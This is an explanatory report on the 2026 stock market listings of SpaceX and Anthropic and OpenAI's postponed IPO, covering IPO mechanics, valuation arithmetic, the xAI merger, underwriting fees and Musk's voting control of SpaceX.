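# The SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic stock market listings: the plans of January 2026 and what became of them

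## What was reported in January 2026, and how a company goes public

At the start of 2026, three of the most valuable private companies in the United States were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time: SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. A company's first public sale of shares is called an initial public offering (IPO), and afterward the shares trade on an exchange. SpaceX held its IPO in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, each raising more money than any company before it. OpenAI postponed its IPO to 2027.

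Two newspaper reports made the plans widely known. Around New Year, George Hammond reported in the Financial Times article *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic could all go public in 2026* that SpaceX had told investors it meant to list within twelve months, that Anthropic had engaged the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and that OpenAI was talking to law firms including Cooley. SpaceX planned to go ahead unless there was a major market disruption, according to iPhone in Canada's summary of the Financial Times report, *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic May Launch IPOs* (2026). In mid-January, Erin Griffith and Lauren Hirsch reported in The New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken early steps towards an IPO, and that SpaceX had interviewed banks to lead one.

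Interviewing banks is a much stronger sign of an approaching listing than hiring lawyers. A company talks to banks when it wants to sell shares fairly soon, but it can hire securities lawyers years ahead because much of their early work (putting contracts, share records and accounts in order) is worth doing anyway. According to City AM's *OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic*, Anthropic called its legal work prudent housekeeping. OpenAI played down the idea of listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had doubted whether public markets suited a company like his. Musk gave no timetable but conceded that the reports about SpaceX were broadly accurate. In January, SpaceX seemed furthest along, Anthropic next and OpenAI last, and events followed that order.

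### What the valuations meant

Both newspapers attached a valuation to each company. The three numbers look alike and have quite different origins.

| Company | Valuation in January 2026 | Origin of the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | about $800 billion | A secondary sale in December 2025, in which existing holders sold shares |
| OpenAI | about $500 billion | A completed sale of employees' shares in October 2025 |
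| Anthropic | about $350 billion | Talks with investors on a new funding round |

Anthropic's was the softest of these, since either side could still have walked away or changed the price. (City AM wrote of a round at "well over $300bn" as already done; the newspapers had the $350 billion round still under discussion.)

Harbour Pumps, an invented company, has 8 million shares. A few employees sell 100,000 of them to an investment fund at $9 each. By convention, a valuation is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, so Harbour Pumps is now valued at $72 million, although nobody has offered $9 for the other 7.9 million shares. The $900,000 goes to the employees, so the company raises no new money. This is called a secondary sale. If the company organises the sale and lets staff and other holders sell at a set price, it is called a tender offer.

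A year later Harbour Pumps holds its IPO at $10 a share. It issues 2 million new shares and receives $20 million for them, which is a primary sale. In the same offering the founders sell 500,000 of their existing shares and keep the $5 million. The company now has 10 million shares, so at $10 each it is worth $100 million. In a private funding round investors would call that figure the post-money valuation, because it includes the $20 million the company has just received.

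Suppose the shares end their first day of trading at $12. The valuation rises to $120 million, but Harbour Pumps gets none of the increase because it had already sold at $10. If it has also promised its staff another 2 million shares, through options and through restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once an employee meets stated conditions, counting those gives a fully diluted valuation of $144 million. The float, the shares that the public can trade, is still only 2.5 million.

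Like the $72 million in this story, SpaceX's $800 billion was a valuation based on the price in a share sale. According to The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*, the sale raised Musk's estimated fortune on paper from $470 billion to $638 billion on 15 December, because it put a new price on all the shares he held.

At this scale, the choice of share count makes a large difference to a company's valuation. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), crediting the news site Axios, gives a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, which again implies 18 billion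 shares. But Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the same price, which implies only about 13.4 billion shares. Leaving out options, stock units and convertible securities would lower the count and may explain the whole difference, though they would then have to make up a quarter of the total.

Valuations also change quickly once a stock trades. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to above $110 on 1 December. With 18 billion shares, that added about half a trillion dollars to the company's valuation in a week. Trading in a small part of the company set this price, because the shares in the IPO were only about 6% of the fully diluted count.

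### The road to a listing

A company that wants to list in the United States starts by hiring lawyers and banks. Several banks usually compete for the work, and the winner becomes the lead underwriter, which runs the IPO, gathers investors' orders and advises on the price. Large offerings have more than one lead underwriter. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's, with 20 other banks in lesser roles.

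The lawyers, bankers and auditors then help the company write its Form S-1, the registration document it must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 includes the prospectus, which tells investors about the company's accounts, risks, main owners and intended use of the money. The company may first submit a draft for the SEC to review out of public view, which is called a confidential filing. The SEC's staff reply with written comments, typically after about a month. They may ask for a clearer account of how the company books its revenue, for example, or a fuller description of a large contract. The company amends the draft and sends it back, often several times. The staff review the company's disclosure and do not judge whether the shares are a good buy.

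A company that files to go public does not have to go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed by late June 2026, according to Feedbagel's *SpaceX, Anthropic, and OpenAI Set Stage for Record-Breaking IPOs*, but of the two, only Anthropic listed that year. The Economist's *SpaceX, Anthropic, and OpenAI prepare for record-breaking IPOs* dates Anthropic's filing to 1 June. Its shares first traded on 19 November, a little under six months later.

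Once the company has resolved the SEC's main questions, it publishes its S-1, at least 15 days before starting its roadshow, a week or two of presentations to fund managers and other likely buyers. (Anthropic's roadshow included a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of creating "an age of miracles" and of the need to manage the technology's risks.) The company announces a price range, investors tell the banks how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the banks build a book of orders.

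A company sets its share price at the end of the roadshow, usually on the evening before trading starts. Anthropic set its price at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. It announced the price on 18 November for an offering of 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). On the same day, the SEC declared the registration effective, which gave the company legal permission to sell the shares.

The next morning the exchange matches buyers with sellers to set an opening price, which can be far from the IPO price. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX sold its shares at $135 and they opened at $150. Anthropic's opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Associated Press' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) gives the typical first-day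 gain from 1980 to 2025 as 7%, a figure from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. The gain goes to the investors who got shares at the IPO price. Anyone who paid $150 for SpaceX at the open bought from one of those investors or from a later holder, because SpaceX had already sold its shares.

Underwriters also hold an over-allotment option, the right to buy extra shares at the IPO price, usually up to 15% of the offering. The banks sell investors 115 shares for every 100 in the basic offering, so they owe 15 that they do not have. If the price drops below the IPO price, they buy those 15 in the market, which supports the price. If the price rises, buying in the market would cost them money, so they use the option to buy the 15 from the company. Anthropic's underwriters had an option on 147 million shares, 15% of the 980 million in the basic offering, and they used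 all of it.

Two totals are therefore reported for Anthropic's IPO. The basic offering raised $81.3 billion, and the option brought the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) stated when the sale closed on 20 November. The IPO was nearly all a primary sale. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, and existing holders, who sold fewer than 24 million shares, received the remaining $2 billion or so. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of a separate class of shares in a private placement, also at $83 a share.

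The last stage is the lock-up, an agreement that bars insiders and employees from selling their shares for a period after the IPO, usually 180 days. Companies often release some shares earlier. Without a lock-up, everyone who had waited years to sell could do so in the same week.

Directors' duties to shareholders who buy in through a listing are more complicated at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit stated in the company's charter.

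### Why they had stayed private, and what computing costs changed

A private company can raise money without most of this, and for more than a decade Silicon Valley's best-known companies did so. City AM attributes this to plentiful private capital and sovereign wealth funds. Tender offers also let staff sell their shares for cash, which had been another reason to list. In 2012 Congress made it easier to stay private by raising the number of shareholders at which a company must start to publish its accounts, in most cases from 500 to 2,000.

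Staying private also spares a company trouble. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* describes the obligations that surround an IPO, including financial reporting, corporate governance, and the rules on insider trading and investor protection. Musk knew such obligations well from running Tesla, his listed car company. In 2018 regulators fined him and Tesla $20 million each over a post in which he said he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private.

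The cost of computing weakened the case for staying private. An AI developer has to make compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease chips, data centres and cloud services in future years. It signs them long before it knows what its models will earn. Because the bills are largely fixed but revenue can vary, the company must keep raising money, in larger and larger amounts. Few private investors can invest that much, and those who can are able to ask for stricter terms each time. A listed company can sell new shares to far more investors, and can do so repeatedly as it needs money. City AM made roughly this argument about all three companies.

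The claim that only the stock market could supply enough cash was reasonable, but it was wrong for at least the first half of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one private round that year, which the Financial Times' *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs set to test limits of AI boom* compares with the $75 billion SpaceX was planning to raise from the public. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May. Evidence from the autumn supports the claim better. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

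In January, The Economist thought that SpaceX was generating cash while the two AI companies burned it. SpaceX had turned its first profit in 2023. It then merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, and took on the costs of developing AI. By its June listing, it was reporting a loss of $8.7 billion for the 15 months to the end of March 2026. Musk said that it was going public to pay for satellites and data centres in space and, eventually, a colony on Mars.

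### How large the offerings were, and what had happened by December

Renaissance Capital, a firm that tracks IPOs, counted 397 in the United States in the boom year of 2021, which raised $142 billion, and 202 in 2025, which raised $44 billion. Hammond's sources expected the three listings together to raise more than all the IPOs of 2025. SpaceX alone raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion, bringing the total for the two companies in 2026 to $168.5 billion, more than all the IPOs of 2021.

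SpaceX's IPO price valued it at about $1.77 trillion, according to Betz and Revell (2026) in *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*. That is more than double January's $800 billion, but the January figure did not include xAI. Global Finance's *SpaceX IPO Would Set Record As First Trillion‑Dollar Offering* gives an estimate of $1.25 trillion for the merged company while it was still private, and the rise from that estimate is about 40%.

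OpenAI's delay became public in September, when The National published *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Two days later, Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quoted Altman as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". The company kept raising money privately and had reportedly taken in $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

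| Date in 2026 | Company | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | SpaceX | First trade on Nasdaq, after raising $75 billion at $135 a share | Associated Press |
| 13 September | OpenAI | No listing in 2026 | The National |
| 18 November | Anthropic | IPO price of $83 a share, about $1.5 trillion fully diluted | Inquisitr |
| 19 November | Anthropic | First trade on Nasdaq; close at $97.17 | ABC News |
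| 19 November | SpaceX | Market value of about $1.95 trillion, down from $2.1 trillion on its first day | ABC News |
| 20 November | Anthropic | IPO closes at $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from the private placement | Anthropic |
| 1 December | Anthropic | Shares above $110 | EconoTimes |
| 1 December | OpenAI | Listing expected in the first half of 2027; private round still open | EconoTimes |

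## SpaceX: the $800 billion share sale and the search for banks

On 12 December 2025, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, wrote to shareholders that the company was preparing for a possible IPO in 2026. In the same letter, he set out the terms of a share sale at $421 a share, which valued the company at $800 billion.

### The December sale

SpaceX held tender offers twice a year. In this offer, new investors, existing investors and SpaceX itself would buy up to $2.56 billion of shares from eligible holders, according to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by GDN Online. *SpaceX sets $800 billion valuation, confirms 2026 IPO plans* (Grush and Ludlow, 2025) also gives the price as $421 a share, up from $212 in July.

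SpaceX's valuation doubled in five months, from $400 billion in July to $800 billion, because its share price rose from $212 to $421. Both valuations imply about 1.9 billion shares. The sale could cover at most 6.1 million of them, about 0.3% of the company.

SpaceX, rather than a market, set this price. Its board discussed the sale on 4 December at Starbase, the company's site in Texas. Two days later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Eyes Record $800 Billion Valuation in Insider Share Sale* (2025) reported that the terms could still change depending on interest from sellers and buyers. The company then fixed one price, $421 a share, for everybody. On an exchange, investors who think a share is overpriced can push its price down by selling it, or by borrowing it and selling it. In this sale, outside investors who thought $421 was too high could only decline to buy, which did not change the price. They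 also had no published accounts to go on. SpaceX was itself one of the buyers, and it stood to gain from a high starting price because it was about to ask the public for a higher one.

The price was still some evidence of SpaceX's value, because outside investors had to be willing to pay it. Every later price was higher, including the one public investors paid in June, though SpaceX was a rather different company by then.

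### Choosing the banks

Johnsen wrote in his letter that the timing and valuation of a listing were uncertain and that SpaceX might not list at all. A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the company hoped to raise well over $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In June, SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. It had bought xAI for $250 billion in the meantime, so the final valuation was close to the December target plus the price of xAI.

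By December SpaceX was interviewing banks, and Reuters considered Morgan Stanley the leading contender because of its close ties to Musk. On 22 January, *SpaceX lines up four Wall Street banks for mega 2026 IPO*, a Reuters story in The Spokesman-Review, named Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley as candidates for the senior roles. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Is Said to Line Up Banks to Lead Mega-IPO* (2026) listed the same four and reported that other banks were still in talks. Citigroup later joined them.

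Banks competing for such a deal rely more on judgement and contacts than on low fees, which rivals can match. They need to know what price the largest funds would accept, which of them would place billion-dollar orders, and how to present the company to them. They also compete on loyalty. Morgan Stanley had Michael Grimes, who had advised Musk for years. Goldman had courted Musk and SpaceX for almost two decades, according to the Financial Times' *How Wall Street pulled off the biggest IPO in history for SpaceX*. Kim Posnett, Goldman's co-head of investment banking, led the drafting of the S-1 in December, the month Reuters reported that Morgan Stanley was ahead. She and her colleagues then sounded out large investors at the World Economic Forum in Davos. They had little time, because Musk wanted the IPO to coincide with a planetary conjunction in early June.

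Goldman won the "lead left" position, which put its name first on the cover of the prospectus. The bank in that position has the main responsibility among the lead underwriters, as Euronews (2026) explained. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, Goldman could also release shareholders from their lock-up early on behalf of all the underwriters.

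Morgan Stanley was listed second, after Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Is Said to Lead SpaceX’s Mega-IPO Bank Lineup* (2026) noted that the next three banks were listed alphabetically, the usual way to show that banks rank equally.

| Bank | Role | Approximate fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | Lead left | $100 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Second lead bank | $100 million |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan | Senior underwriters | $75 million each |
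| 18 others | Underwriters | $75 million between them |

The fee figures for the five senior banks come from the Financial Times, and the last row is the remainder of the total. Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that quotes the cover of the final prospectus, gives that total as $500 million, or $0.90 a share. The fee table in the 3 June filing was still blank, but other numbers in the filing imply nearly the same total. SpaceX expected the $75 billion offering to add $74,446 million to its tangible net worth, a difference of $554 million. About $55 million of that was for lawyers, printing and other expenses, which leaves about $499 million for the banks.

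SpaceX paid its banks a fee of only 0.67%, compared with the 7% that banks commonly charge on a mid-sized American IPO. Shortly before the pricing, Fortune (2026) had expected 0.75%, a rate that Goldman had once accepted to win work from the US Treasury. The banks also agreed to take no fee on the over-allotment shares, which cost them another $75 million, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (2026). They still had good reason to use the option, because the shares traded above $135 from the start.

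Fortune argued that the stated fee would be only a small part of what Wall Street earned from the deal. That is plausible, because a lead bank helps decide which of its clients get scarce shares, and those clients bring it other business. SpaceX also told investors that it planned to raise more debt and equity once it was public, and it would need banks for that too.

### Data centres in orbit

In the December letter Johnsen gave three uses for the money: an "insane flight rate" for Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX was still testing; AI data centres in space; and a base on the Moon. By June, the first use of proceeds listed in the S-1 was expanding computing for AI.

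SpaceX's argument for putting data centres in orbit starts with the supply of electricity. American power generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year in the next two years, while AI companies wanted new data centres much faster. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and SpaceX estimates that a solar panel there produces more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground. The satellites would use this power to run AI chips and send the results to users through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Once a satellite is in orbit, its energy costs next to nothing. The plan therefore makes financial sense if the savings on power and sites exceed the extra cost of building for space and launching, and SpaceX already had the cheapest launches. It expected to launch the first of these satellites as early as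 2028.

SpaceX eventually aimed to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. The company assumed satellites that carry 100 kilowatts per metric ton, so it would have to lift a million tons a year, about 450 times the 2,213 tons it lifted in 2025. That 2025 total was more than 80% of what the world sent to orbit. The current version of Starship is designed to carry 100 tons, so the goal would require 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day. When SpaceX filed, Starship had made 12 test flights and had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit.

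Cooling and repairs are also harder in orbit. A data centre on Earth gives up its heat to air or water, but a satellite in a vacuum has to radiate it away, which takes large surfaces. SpaceX nonetheless counts cooling among the advantages of orbit. Failed chips are hard to replace there, so the company planned to test the hardware thoroughly on the ground and shift work to other satellites when something broke. In the warnings that every prospectus contains, SpaceX told investors that these plans, a main reason for the offering, involved "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" and might never make money.

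Orbital data centres are a long-term ambition of Musk's and only partly explain why SpaceX needed cash in 2026. In the first three months of that year the company made $10.1 billion of capital investments, including $7.7 billion in AI. The first AI satellites were at least two years off, so the AI money was going into chips and buildings on the ground.

### The purchase of xAI

Most of that spending came with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Musk also controlled xAI, which had owned the social network X since March 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In his announcement, Musk wrote of satellites harnessing "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs", as Fortune (2026) reported. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, or $1.25 trillion together, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*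 (2026). A Reuters report in The News described the deal as the largest acquisition on record, ahead of Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann for $203 billion in 2000.

SpaceX paid for xAI almost entirely in shares, exchanging 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* gives share prices of $526.59 for SpaceX and $75.46 for xAI, which match this ratio. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 per share in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. xAI's holders received roughly 475 million SpaceX shares, a fifth of the merged company.

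The trillion-dollar figure for SpaceX is even weaker evidence of value than December's $800 billion, because only the ratio between the two companies' valuations matters in a share swap. Had Musk valued SpaceX at $2 trillion and xAI at $500 billion, xAI's holders would have received the same fifth of the combined company. But SpaceX did pay cash at the merger price in the spring, when it bought back some of its ordinary shares at an average of $105.32 each, equivalent to $526.59 before the five-for-one split in May.

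SpaceX submitted its draft S-1 confidentially on 1 April, two months after the merger. Because Musk had controlled both companies, SpaceX had to recast its past accounts as if the two had always been one company.

| 2025, in $ billions, rounded | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space (rockets) | 4.1 | -0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
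| AI (xAI and X) | 3.2 | -6.4 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | -2.6 | 20.7 |

Without the AI business, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025. With it, the company had a loss of $2.6 billion. The change reached further back as well: in 2023 the rocket and Starlink businesses together had an operating profit of about $0.5 billion, but the recast accounts show an operating loss of $3.5 billion for that year. Net losses for the 15 months to March 2026 add up to $9.2 billion. (The figure of $8.7 billion sometimes given for that period fits only its last twelve months.)

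The merger also let SpaceX present itself as an AI company. It told investors that its possible markets were worth $28.5 trillion a year, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion. Its AI business brought in 17% of its revenue in 2025, and much of that came from X, which sells advertising and subscriptions. Of the 6.3 million people who paid for a subscription in March 2026, 4.4 million were paying for X and 1.9 million for Grok. Its largest AI contract was with Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed in May 2026 to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, although either side can cancel at 90 days' notice after the first three months. By the time SpaceX listed, most of its spending went to AI, but most of its revenue still came from internet service.

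Musk had a stake in both companies, and SpaceX's other shareholders gave up part of a profitable company for a share in a heavily loss-making one. He has some defence in the exchange ratio, which gave xAI's holders 20% of the merged company. They would have received 22% at the latest private valuations before the merger, which were $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI. But a private valuation doesn't establish that xAI was worth close to $230 billion.

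SpaceX pointed to its own history to justify the losses. Revenue from rockets helped to pay for Starlink, which needed years of investment and then became the most profitable part of the company. This is a good argument for patience, but the sums are now far larger. SpaceX raised a little over $9 billion of equity to build its rocket and Starlink businesses over more than two decades, while its AI segment made $12.7 billion of capital investments in 2025 alone. Grok also has several strong competitors, whereas Starlink had very few when it started.

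It is also unclear why data centres in orbit required a merger. SpaceX launches satellites for other companies under contract and could have done the same for xAI. SpaceX said that a single company designing the chips, satellites, rockets and models would work faster and more cheaply. That may be right, but the merger also gave xAI a claim on SpaceX's cash, and later on the proceeds of the IPO, which a launch contract could not have done.

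SpaceX's merger with xAI took effect on the day Musk announced it, so no regulator held it up. Domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal* had predicted intense regulatory scrutiny because of SpaceX's sensitive government contracts. The American government does depend on SpaceX, which flew 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security launches in 2025.

### From $421 to $135

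An employee's 100 SpaceX shares were worth $42,100 at the December 2025 tender price. The split in May turned them into 500 shares, so the December price was equivalent to $84.20 per new share. At the IPO price of $135, the 500 shares were worth $67,500, or 60% more. The company's headline valuation rose by 121% over the same six months. If the shares had risen as much, they would have been worth about $92,900.

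| Date | Price, adjusted for the split | Shares implied | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025, tender offer | $84.20 | 9.5 billion | $800 billion |
| February 2026, merger with xAI | $105.32 | 11.9 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| June 2026, IPO | $135.00 | 13.1 billion | $1.77 trillion |

The gap arose because the number of shares grew by 3.6 billion, or 38%. SpaceX issued about 2.4 billion to xAI's holders and 0.56 billion to the public, and the June count also includes Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares. These add up to somewhat more than 3.6 billion, probably because the December count included about 0.6 billion employee options and RSUs, which the June count leaves out.

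Issuing new shares raises a company's valuation, but it makes the existing shares more valuable only if the company receives something worth more than the shares it issues. SpaceX received xAI for the first group of new shares and $75 billion in cash for the second. Musk's restricted shares brought in no money, and he keeps them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market value targets and meets one further condition. For a billion of the shares, that condition is a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, and for the rest it is data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times what SpaceX hopes to launch annually. At $135 each, the restricted shares account for about $176 billion of the $1.77 trillion valuation.

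## SpaceX: the June 2026 offering and the months after it

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026 and amended it twice in early June, according to Orthogonal.info. It began its roadshow on 4 June, 15 days after publication, which was the earliest the rules allowed.

### What each business added to the case for the price

At the IPO price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue. It lost $4.9 billion that year, and only one of its three segments made an operating profit.

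That segment was Starlink, whose revenue grew by 48% in 2025 and made up 61% of the company's total, according to Sacra's *SpaceX*. The second-quarter results that SpaceX (2026) published in August show the growth continuing. Subscribers doubled in a year, from 6 million to 12 million, but the average subscriber's monthly payment fell from $85 to $66, so revenue from consumers rose by only 44%. Sales to businesses and governments more than doubled and now make up about two-fifths of Starlink's revenue.

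Starlink is a very good business, but it can't justify SpaceX's price on its own. That price valued the company at about 400 times Starlink's 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion.

SpaceX's rocket business looks worse in the accounts than it is. In the first half of 2026 the company launched 78 rockets, and 61 of them carried its own payloads, mostly Starlink satellites. The three segments' revenues add up exactly to the company's total, so the rocket business records no revenue from launching for Starlink. The rocket business also pays for Starship's development. In the second quarter it spent $1.08 billion on research and development, more than its revenue of $962 million. Without that spending, its loss of $542 million would have been a profit of $534 million. The rockets are valuable to shareholders mainly because they launch Starlink satellites cheaply, and they might one day do the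 same for data centres in orbit.

SpaceX told investors that most of its value would come from AI, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports. The accounts in its S-1 gave little support for this. In the first three months of 2026, the AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, of which $343 million was advertising.

The best evidence for the AI business was the contract with Anthropic. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay more each month than the whole segment had brought in over the previous quarter. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years. But either side could cancel early, so only about six months of payments, or $7.5 billion, were firm when the companies signed.

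SpaceX had bought xAI, whose purpose was to build models that compete with Anthropic's. Under this contract, SpaceX instead rents its chips to Anthropic, which is evidence of demand for SpaceX's computing power but not for Grok. Renting out computing power can be profitable, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do it too.

### The offering and its proceeds

SpaceX gave a single expected price of $135 a share, instead of a price range, in its filing of 3 June, before the roadshow began. On 11 June it sold 555,555,555 shares at that price, for just under $75 billion. All the shares were sold by the company itself, not by existing shareholders.

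The underwriters also used their over-allotment option in full, buying another 83,333,333 shares and bringing the total to 638,888,888, or about 5% of the company. At $135 each, the shares come to $86.25 billion, but SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives "gross proceeds" of about $85.7 billion.

The $85.7 billion mistakenly described as "gross" is the net amount, which is $86.25 billion minus the banks' $500 million fee and about $55 million of other expenses. SpaceX reported the same figure as "net proceeds" in its August results.

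Over-allotment shares also confuse comparisons with other record offerings. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) gives the previous record, Saudi Aramco's 2019 listing, as $29.4 billion, which includes over-allotment shares, while GovConWire gives $25.6 billion, which doesn't. SpaceX raised nearly three times as much as Aramco whether one counts these shares for both companies or for neither. The $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in November also includes over-allotment shares. Counting them for both companies, Anthropic raised about $7 billion more than SpaceX, a much smaller margin than a comparison with $75 billion suggests.

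Soon after the offering, on 23 June, SpaceX priced $25 billion of bonds, mainly to repay a bridge loan, which is a short-term loan a company uses until it arranges longer-term financing (SpaceX, *Investor Updates*, 2026). The bonds pay average interest of 5.855%, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. At the end of June the company held $100 billion in cash and securities.

### Individual investors at home and abroad

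Funds usually get most of the shares in a large IPO. SpaceX planned to reserve up to 30% for individual investors, about three times the usual portion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (April 2026). Thirty per cent of the basic offering would be about 167 million shares, worth $22.5 billion, or half of what all American IPOs raised in 2025.

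SpaceX reserved up to an additional 5% for employees and people its executives chose. They could buy shares at the IPO price, with no lock-up on those shares.

Foreign regulators generally require a prospectus that meets their own rules before a company can sell shares to individuals, so many American companies sell only to professional investors abroad. SpaceX prepared a European prospectus for individuals in Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and submitted it to Germany's financial regulator. It also made offers in Canada, Australia and Japan, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and to residents of the United Kingdom, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026).

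The European offer was limited to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the basic offering. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) also set a maximum price of $162. SpaceX could therefore have raised its price by up to 20% if demand had been strong enough, but it chose to keep it at $135.

SpaceX had good reasons to want individual buyers. Musk has a large following, and his admirers are probably less likely than a fund manager to turn down shares priced at 95 times revenue. Many small shareholders also have less bargaining power than a few large ones.

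George Noble, a former Fidelity fund manager quoted by The Next Web, took a harsher view. He argued that the arrangement would give insiders, who had bought at much lower prices, buyers for their shares. This is wrong about the IPO itself, because no insider sold shares in it. It applies better to the following months, when lock-ups began to end and early holders could sell to the public at market prices.

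### Musk's control of the company

SpaceX has two classes of ordinary shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds most of them. In its prospectus, SpaceX put his voting power after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters fully used their option to buy additional shares. They did, so he held 82.3% of the votes when the offering closed.

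Musk's share of the company is much smaller. The Next Web put it at about 42% in April, with 79% of the votes. If all his shares were Class B and everybody else held Class A, he would have 420 of every 478 votes, or 88%. His actual percentage of the votes is lower because some of his shares are Class A and other people hold some of the Class B.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, endowments and other asset owners with about $5.2 trillion, gave higher figures in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board. The letter, dated 9 June, three days before trading began, said that Musk's voting power would rise from 85.1% before the offering to 88.4% after it. The 88.4% figure conflicts with the prospectus, and a rise is odd in any case, because selling new shares to others should reduce Musk's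 percentage. The 85.1% figure need not conflict with the prospectus, because it describes an earlier date.

The dispute over percentages makes little difference, because Musk would keep control even with far fewer votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. The Class B rights do not expire, and a Class B share loses its extra votes only when its owner transfers it.

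SpaceX is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay.

Shareholders who are outvoted can sometimes sue, but SpaceX has limited this as well. It moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. A recent Texas law lets a company set a minimum stake of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX set the minimum at 3%. At the IPO price, a stake that size costs about $53 billion and equals more than three-fifths of the shares sold in the offering.

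To put a proposal to a shareholder vote, a shareholder must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the voting power between them, so none of them can meet the second condition without asking Musk for his support.

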